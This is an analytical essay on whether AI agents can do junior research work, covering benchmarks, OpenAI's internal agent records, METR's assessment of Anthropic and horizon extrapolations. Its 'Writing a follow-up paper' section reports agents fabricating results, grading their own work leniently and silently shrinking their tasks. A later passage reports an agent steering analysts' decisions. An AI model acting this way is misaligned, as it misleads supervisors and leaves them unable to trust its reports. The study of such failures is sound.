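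Under this explanation, length matters only because a longer task has more places where an obstacle can occur. Running the agent again wouldn't help, but a supervisor who took over for one hour might rescue a project of several weeks. The 5% depends as much on the tasks as on the agent. It would be higher in work that requires many unfamiliar judgments and lower in a long but routine code migration.

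The evidence favours this explanation over a limit on length itself. Length does cause some failures directly, because slips go uncaught and information ends up far back in the record. Reasoning models have reduced the first problem, and better notes can reduce the second. It is unknown how much of the decline remains once difficulty is held fixed. Zhao suggests measuring this by giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

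## Tests of research work that has no quick score

People judge most of what a junior researcher produces. For example, a supervisor reads an explanation of why a model got worse, decides whether to believe it, and may learn only weeks later that it was wrong. Timed contests and time horizons mostly use programs to score results, so they provide little evidence about this part of the job. Hard-to-score tasks, whose results no program can grade quickly and reliably, take more work to study because experts must grade the results or write detailed grading rules. There are few experiments on such tasks. Most are small, and nearly all date from 2025 and 2026.

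### Code that passes its tests

In its original time-horizon study, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, even within a set it describes as much "cleaner" than most paid work. Such work tends to involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score.

It is harder to say exactly what makes a task easy for an agent. ryan_greenblatt has suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR has offered a similar explanation for agents' better results on MirrorCode, another programming benchmark, where each task has a precise specification. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong analysis, looked for such patterns in METR's data and found little or no support for them. Its author mostly blames the data and the method. That seems fair, because a program can score nearly every task in the data, so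 the data can't show much about tasks without a score.

A more direct test is to score the same work in two ways. In 2025 METR gave agents from early that year 18 real tasks from two large open-source code repositories. It scored the results automatically, by running tests, and holistically, by considering whether someone could use the code as it stood. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes. Some of it lacked adequate tests, and some broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. The comparison is evidence that automatic scores run too high, but with only 18 tasks it is weaker evidence of how much.

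METR followed this in 2026 with a study of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

A rejection rate that high would greatly change the meaning of a time horizon. Suppose half of an agent's passing work were unacceptable at every task length. Claude Opus 4.6, which is predicted to pass 80% of 70-minute tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks, would then produce acceptable work on 40% and 25% of them, respectively. It would have no 50% time horizon for acceptable work, because even a perfect pass rate would give only 50%. The real share probably varies with the task and the model, so this is an illustration, not a correction to METR's figures.

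A rejected submission also isn't necessarily a failure. Maintainers send back code from new colleagues too, and a newcomer who fixes the formatting and resubmits has done the job. Junior-researcher work should be judged by how much of the reviewer's time each correction takes. A missing test may take a minute to point out, while a change built on a misunderstanding of the project may take longer to explain than to rewrite.

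### Requests in the middle of a project

Agents can misunderstand a project even when their code runs perfectly. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 75 tasks from real projects that researchers had been working on with AI agents. For each task, the team picked one request, such as fixing code that had crashed or adding a new table to a draft, and restored the project's files to the moment before the original agent replied, without tidying them. The tested agent gets about 41 files on average, which can include outdated drafts, failed attempts and files with misleading names. It also gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten per task.

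A hidden checklist of requirements, with 16 yes-or-no items on average, determines the score. The researcher stated some of the requirements, and a competent colleague could infer the rest from the project. Any solution that meets the requirements counts. To test the judge that marks the checklists, the team gave it empty submissions, which should score near zero, and fabricated ones that only looked complete.

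In one task, the agent had to get a stalled training run going again. Two attempts restarted it, but only one met all 20 requirements. The other met 16 because it had changed how the program handled coordinates and computed errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the project's reference paper. A test that checked only whether training ran would have passed both, and the researcher could have spent days collecting results from the wrong method.

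Lin and colleagues ran seven models three times on every task and counted an attempt as a success only if it met every requirement. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded 66.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 56.9%, while the other five stayed below 40%. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3, each scored about 69% when the team checked only the requested deliverables and general good practice. Their scores fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4% when the team also checked the requirements that came from the project's history and files.

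Some of that drop occurs simply because a longer checklist gives an agent more chances to fail. An agent that independently met each of 16 requirements 97% of the time would meet them all 61% of the time. At 92% per requirement, it would meet them all 26% of the time. But the extra requirements also separated models that had looked equally good, so the agents differed in how well they understood the project as well as in how carefully they worked.

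Easier scoring can hide this. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max reportedly scores 93.0% on a version of PaperBench that marks the code without checking that it runs or reproduces the paper's results. On ARE-bench, it is one of the five models that score below 40%. PaperBench gives partial credit, which explains some of the difference, but a supervisor who needs a repaired experiment can't do much with a partial repair.

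All of these tasks are research assistance, since a person chose each request and described what they wanted. The best agent still missed something in a third of its attempts. The length of the agent's own work is unlikely to be the main cause of these misses, because a single request is short compared with a whole project. The project's length may still matter, because every week adds decisions that later work has to be consistent with.

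### Judging what is worth doing

A junior researcher must also decide what to measure and which ideas deserve more time. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident assessment would need more tests and more information from Anthropic.

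METR's November update went further in this direction. In one new test, models designed AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is close to what a junior researcher at METR does. An evaluation can look sensible and still measure the wrong thing, or contain a loophole that becomes clear only once agents exploit it. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

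Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) likewise reports both the improved rating and the lack of any design good enough for METR to use. The bar probably stands for a respectable attempt, which is less than METR needs before it adopts a design. A new hire whose proposals were respectable but never usable would still need a good deal of help.

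The ratings also have no units. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time or use it to predict when the next model will produce a design METR wants. METR included only a few judgment tasks, according to Faisal. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

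One test is to count how often a model agrees with experts. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers reported being strongly confident in which one they preferred. Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

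Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, luck alone could move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing and probably below the human level. The human level comes from pairs that the team selected for agreement, and researchers would presumably agree less often on ordinary proposals. Because the test measures agreement, a model would also lose marks for correctly rating down a kind of project that experienced researchers mistakenly favor. Still, a laboratory that wants an agent to choose projects without supervision would have little reason to trust one that scored 60%.

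### Judging which experiment to run

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the work is scored at the end. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates skill at planning experiments from skill at programming. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the outcome, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. The eight problems are new, open-ended and typical of work at leading AI companies. Work on each problem ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

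Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the baseline. The measure of skill is how little computing power a researcher needs for experiments:

compute multiplier = computing the expert used to reach a score / computing the model used to reach the same score

Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 17 chip-hours where the expert used 40. The 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, or about 35 chip-hours down to nine, so the model is probably better than the best of a few experts, though possibly not by much. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

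The pace of improvement depends heavily on the choice of measure. The best compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and about every three months after that. Measured by the models' final scores, the same benchmark shows a steady doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible because a small lead in results late in the work can mean a large saving, as with the speed-up in METR's uplift pilot. The multiplier would matter to a laboratory short of chips, but it is weaker evidence that models have started finding things that experts would have missed.

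TasteVal is therefore good evidence that agents can exercise some kinds of research judgment. Choosing the most informative experiment and interpreting disappointing results are central to a researcher's job, and a model that only wrote code quickly would do badly at them. But in TasteVal the model never has to decide whether the problem deserves 40 chip-hours or whether the score measures anything useful. Mythos 5 made mistakes on decisions like these in METR's open-ended task.

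### Writing a follow-up paper

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on almost all the work of a research project. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had published. Most of the problems are in physics, chemistry and materials science, with a few in machine learning, and an agent can work on all of them by computer. In one, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems, including this one, are exploratory, so the agent must work out which experiment would answer the question before running it.

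Each scientist also listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. An AI model drafted these lists, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents saw all the conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They could use the internet and had no time limit. Agents often stopped before finishing, so the team relaunched them up to five times. This should have reduced the effect of early stopping, which held back o1 on PaperBench.

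Nine agents wrote 135 papers, spending about 14 hours on each. None met every condition. The most common failure was dishonest reporting. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done, didn't match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom reconsidered an approach, and reduced the scope of their assigned tasks without saying so.

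The zero may partly reflect a severe standard, since every item on the lists had to pass. The team compared the papers with the scientists' conditions rather than with follow-ups by human newcomers, and a graduate student might often miss a condition too. The sample was also small, at 15 problems per agent. An agent with a true success rate of 18% on such problems would still fail all 15 about one time in twenty.

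Integrity results differed widely between models. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, the slightly older GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed it. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead might partly reflect bias towards its own work. However, the items are fairly factual, such as whether a number in the paper appears in the logs, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general verdict on quality would. As judge, GPT-6 Astra also failed all of its own papers overall.

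Fabricated results affect whether an agent could replace a junior researcher. A supervisor can help a newcomer who honestly reports that an experiment failed. But if an agent's report may describe experiments that never happened, the supervisor has to check the logs behind every claim, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. Fabrication is a problem of reliability more than of taste, and it has little to do with how long the work takes a person.

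### Whether judgment is a barrier or a lag

The results fit poorly with the idea that task length separates an assistant from a junior researcher. Fable 5 did little better than guessing when it compared two research proposals, which takes an expert far less than a day. Yet the best model beat the experts on TasteVal's problems, which can run for five days. The two tests differ mainly in whether the agent has a measurable result to guide it. Work without such a result also tends to be longer, which may be why length has looked like the dividing line.

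A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. That would make judgment harder for models to learn, but not impossible. Evaluation designs have improved in a year from clearly inadequate to borderline, and TasteVal's scores have risen since 2023. On this evidence, models' weakness in judgment is at least partly a delay, and judgment will probably not remain exclusive to humans.

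But a lag of unknown length still matters, because someone deciding in December 2026 whether an agent can run a project alone needs to know what it can do now. The best current agents still choose poor goals, miss unstated requirements and sometimes misreport their work. The different kinds of judgment also don't seem to improve together. Models have passed the level of a few experts at planning experiments towards a fixed score, but in August they were well below the human level at choosing among proposals. No study has tracked the second skill across enough models to show how fast it is improving.

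People can supply the missing judgment, but only if they exercise it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option where the analysts had a decision to make, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent need not have been a mistake. But the result does mean that an agent can end up making a project's important choices while a person is nominally in charge, whether or not the agent is good enough to make them.

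## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies can study the work their own researchers hand to agents every day, whereas even tests built from real projects use tasks that someone picked for testing agents. OpenAI published figures from such records on 6 September and 18 November 2026. They show agents finishing much less of the longer work alone than METR's time horizons suggest. Yet on 5 November METR concluded that OpenAI's rival Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be true if agents can speed up research without working alone.

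### How OpenAI judges its agents

For the September post, OpenAI analysed coding-agent sessions that people in its research organisation had started for work. It counts everyone there as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long each would have taken a person.

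The September success rates leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 60 have clear outcomes, and 28 of those succeed. The reported success rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The omitted tasks probably include many that are hard to score, since a reader can tell from a log whether a program ran but seldom whether an explanation was right.

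OpenAI also recorded that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A researcher may intervene because the agent needs help or because they have changed their mind about what they want. Either way, a success rate that includes these tasks measures the combined performance of the researcher and the agent.

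### Success by task length

The November post reports how often agents succeeded without any intervention. For tasks that take a human two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a rough time horizon for this work. The table places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

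| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the slow end of METR's November estimate. The implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited growth in the 80% horizon, as in METR's own fits. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Even so, one could use the same records to claim either rapid growth or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen.

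Better agents may not explain all of the rise in estimated success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents, but understate it if they began delegating harder tasks of the same length.

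Some evidence suggests that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are giving it more ambitious tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Those users are not OpenAI's researchers, who may have behaved differently. OpenAI could separate the effect of changing tasks from that of changing agents by giving a sample of March's tasks to October's agents.

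Researchers have little reason to delegate a task they expect an agent to fail, so agents would probably succeed on fewer than 46% of all two-to-four-hour tasks in the laboratory. OpenAI also changed its method for the November comparison, so these rates can't be compared with the September ones.

### Success by kind of work

Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded without help on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the latter result a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the other 75% includes any tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in.

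The gap between these two kinds of work is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between October's two length groups, where the longer tasks are twice as long. Length may explain some of the difference between kinds of work, if inference code takes longer to write. But the figures fit the pattern in METR's repeated runs, where results depended more on the task than on luck. An OpenAI researcher deciding whether to delegate a task would learn more from the kind of task than from the hours it would take.

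Agents also make few of the decisions. OpenAI sorted agents' output by phase of research and found that every category grew between January and August, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. In interviews for the November post, researchers criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than agents at coming up with ideas.

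### What an agent-workday measures

Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people there worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

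eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure is not evidence that research is three times faster or that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three employees. An agent that runs for 24 hours adds three agent-workdays whether or not it solves the problem. Four agents trying the same repair in parallel add four times the running time of one, though the researcher needs only one repair. The figure can also understate what agents contribute, since they often complete a task several times faster than a person.

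OpenAI has other signs that work is moving faster. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. They posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance had dropped. These records suggest that agents remove delays, but they don't show how much sooner a project finishes.

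A survey in the November post comes closer to measuring value. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The Rundown AI says the exchange was for three months of access. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents get about as much done as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues. Even so, the gain their answers imply is far below the running-time figures.

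### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that company records contradict METR's chart and the forecasts built on it. Naam compares 80% horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks predict. METR has not measured every model, so Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. The converted horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI's models and 41 times for Google's.

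Naam also gives a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure seems reasonable, since the rough curve through October's success rates gives 16 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure is harder to accept, because METR's November measurements put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, and an 80% horizon should be far shorter. The 80% horizon was a tenth of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and it would be about a third if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. Those fractions would give the best public models 80% horizons of roughly three to nine hours, or 13 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 fit that range, but 133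 and 177 are probably several times too high.

The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate, though still large. METR's figure at that rate is 27 hours of human work, or about three working days, which is about 12 times the two and a quarter hours implied by OpenAI's October figures.

Naam's claim about growth depends even more on the success rate. He finds that at 80%, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The table above shows the same slow growth at 80% since March, but at 50% the internal horizon kept up reasonably well with those extrapolations.

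Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that some components of the work were becoming automated but humans remained involved. Horizons as short as Naam's nine minutes would be consistent with these findings.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. The conversion adds error, especially for strong models, whose horizons METR itself finds hard to measure precisely. This is a good reason to distrust the 26.7 hours, but it weakens the main argument much less, because METR's direct measurements show a twelvefold gap without any conversion. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them. He credits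 METR with recognising this bias and trying to reduce it.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case the best models anywhere would have longer horizons than those two companies see with their own. But another company's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's internal results with a prediction for that company's models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and without such data outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's agents do better on its own work.

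The remaining objection, which is more damaging, is that some requests may be impossible. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its collection, but a researcher can ask for a speed-up that doesn't exist, or for the cause of a pattern that turns out to be noise. If more than a fifth of requests at every length are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. The next table shows the curve refitted to OpenAI's October figures after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks.

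| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 15% | 3 h 31 min | 34 min |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 18 min |

If 30% of requests were impossible, which would be a large share, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be nearly five times as long, and METR's would be about seven times as long as OpenAI's instead of 33 times. The share of impossible requests is therefore worth knowing before anyone bases a forecast on internal 80% horizons. Under the same assumption, METR's 50% horizon would still be almost five times as long as OpenAI's.

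There is also no human baseline for the internal work. OpenAI counts an agent as unaided only if nobody steps in, but a capable new hire might also need a question answered or a misunderstanding corrected during a half-day task. On METR's tasks, people succeed only about half the time when the task takes an hour and a half, so they don't reach 80% at these lengths either. OpenAI's agents may well be less dependable than new hires, as the complaints about their judgment suggest, but we can't tell from the 46% by how much.

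The comparison counts most strongly against a literal reading of METR's chart. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent will finish half of the three-day tasks a researcher gives it in ordinary laboratory work. Researchers can still get a great deal from an agent that needs help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the overall pace of AI R&D. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

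METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The news agency AP (2026) omits this limit when it reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

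The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7. With public models alone, someone could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

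The result depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public scores alone make some acceleration likely, but they are weak evidence that the pace has doubled.

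METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the explanation. But METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR had no experiment in which some teams worked without AI, so the 80% is a judgment, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

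Readers can't check how METR reached that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and describe the redactions. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The doubling is therefore best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, which public scores partly support.

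An earlier disagreement shows how much wording can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed in a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

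That same autumn, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The companies may really differ, or Google may have used a stricter standard of significance. METR has no matching assessment of Google to settle the question.

### How much faster researchers must work

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

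AI progress comes from better algorithms, which depend on researchers' ideas, and from more computing power, which people can't speed up just by working faster. In Anthropic's example, each normally improves threefold in a year, for a ninefold advance overall, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold advance. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal rate because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

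Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates very roughly ten times the labour, meaning that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This is worth more than ten times the staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

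This result depends heavily on the square root. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress would take less than five times the labour, and if it were 0.3, almost 40 times. Choosing better experiments would also reduce the requirement, because it would get more out of the same chips.

Direct evidence on productivity is mixed. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Their impressions deserve some suspicion, because METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

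Anthropic's records of code avoid that problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and found an uplift from coding agents of more than two in all of them. But the calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected half of the agents' changes that passed tests. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

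These figures are compatible with a large uplift at Anthropic but do not establish a tenfold one. If the uplift is closer to twofold or threefold, either the pace of progress has risen by much less than a factor of two or Cotra's model understates labour's effect on progress.

### Speeding up research without handing it over

An agent that often fails when working alone can still save researchers a lot of time if they can fix its failures quickly. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand, while briefing an agent and checking its result takes 20 minutes. The agent succeeds alone 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did in October. If the researcher has to redo every failure by hand, the average task takes just under two hours of human time, a speed-up of about 1.5. If another 20 minutes of advice is enough to fix each failure, the average falls to about 31 minutes, and the speed-up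 is almost six.

The agent is no more autonomous in the second case, because a person still chooses the task, spots the mistake and decides when the work is good enough. The time saved depends on how easy mistakes are to notice and correct, so it is greater for work that can be tested quickly. This helps explain why METR found the acceleration on well-specified tasks. Researchers can also brief one agent while others are running, and so use the waiting time to supervise several projects.

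The work that people still do themselves limits how much agents can speed up research. If choosing ideas and judging results used to take 10% of a researcher's time and can't be made faster, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. If they used to take 30%, the limit is just over three times. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A tenfold speedup would therefore either leave people doing almost nothing but choosing ideas and judging results, or require agents to speed up that work too.

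Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads rather than assists with. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share of work Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it may overstate Claude's share.

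Even taken at face value, the 26% of work that Claude led can explain only a small part of a large uplift. If that work had taken people no time and the rest had gone at the old speed, Anthropic's researchers would have been about 1.35 times as productive (1 / 0.74). Any gain beyond that has to come from the other 74%, where people still led and agents assisted.

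## Extrapolating to projects that last weeks

In June METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. To estimate when a later model might do so, forecasters extrapolate the growth in time horizons from the 27 hours METR reported in November 2026 to the length of a whole project. The estimated date depends mainly on the doubling time, and how to interpret it depends on how closely the project resembles METR's tasks.

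### From a doubling time to a date

If a horizon of h hours doubles every T months, it reaches h × 2^(m/T) hours after m months. Setting this equal to a target length and solving for m gives:

m = T × log2(target / h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Going from 27 hours to 200 takes 2.9 doublings, or 10.4 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table gives the months needed for other lengths and doubling times. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. The seven-month doubling time is the trend from 2019 to early 2025.

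| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | T = 2.1 | T = 3.6 | T = 4.9 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 18.4 |
| Five weeks (200 hours) | 2.9 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 20.2 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 13.0 | 22.4 | 30.4 | 43.5 |

The forecasts count from the measured model's release, because counting from the evaluator's report would push every date back by the time spent on testing. A reasonable start date for the 27-hour horizon is 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, was already online. From that date, the four doubling times put a 200-hour horizon in March 2027, July 2027, November 2027 and May 2028. A year-long horizon could come between October 2027 and April 2030.

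Starting from the line fitted through many models is safer still, because the best model's score at any given time may be high by chance. If the line stood at 20 hours when one model scored 27, extrapolating from that model would give dates about a month and a half too early, assuming task length doubles every 3.6 months.

A mistake in the doubling time usually matters more than a mistake in the starting horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of METR's original time-horizon paper, shows this with OpenAI's o1. The model had a horizon of 39 minutes, so a month of work was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Halving the starting horizon would add one doubling, or about 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years. Fewer than three doublings now remain to reach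 200 hours, so the starting horizon matters relatively more than it did then.

All of these dates are for 50% success. The 80% horizon is probably between a tenth and just under a third of the 50% horizon, which gives a starting point of 2.7 to 8.6 hours.

| Five-week tasks at 80% success | Doublings | T = 2.1 | T = 3.6 | T = 4.9 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 8.6 hours | 4.5 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 31.7 |
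| Starting from 2.7 hours | 6.2 | 13.0 | 22.4 | 30.4 | 43.5 |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% date falls between January and July 2028, six to twelve months after the 50% date. This assumes both horizons grow equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found this to be true of models up to early 2025, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. OpenAI's records of its own agents suggest otherwise, because the 80% horizon they imply barely rose between March and October 2026.

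Those records would also move the 50% date from July 2027 to the middle of 2029. They imply a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on work that researchers actually delegated, doubling roughly every five months, which puts 200 hours six and a half doublings away. That pace comes from only two months of data, but the two-year difference shows how much the date depends on the kind of work.

### METR's own projections

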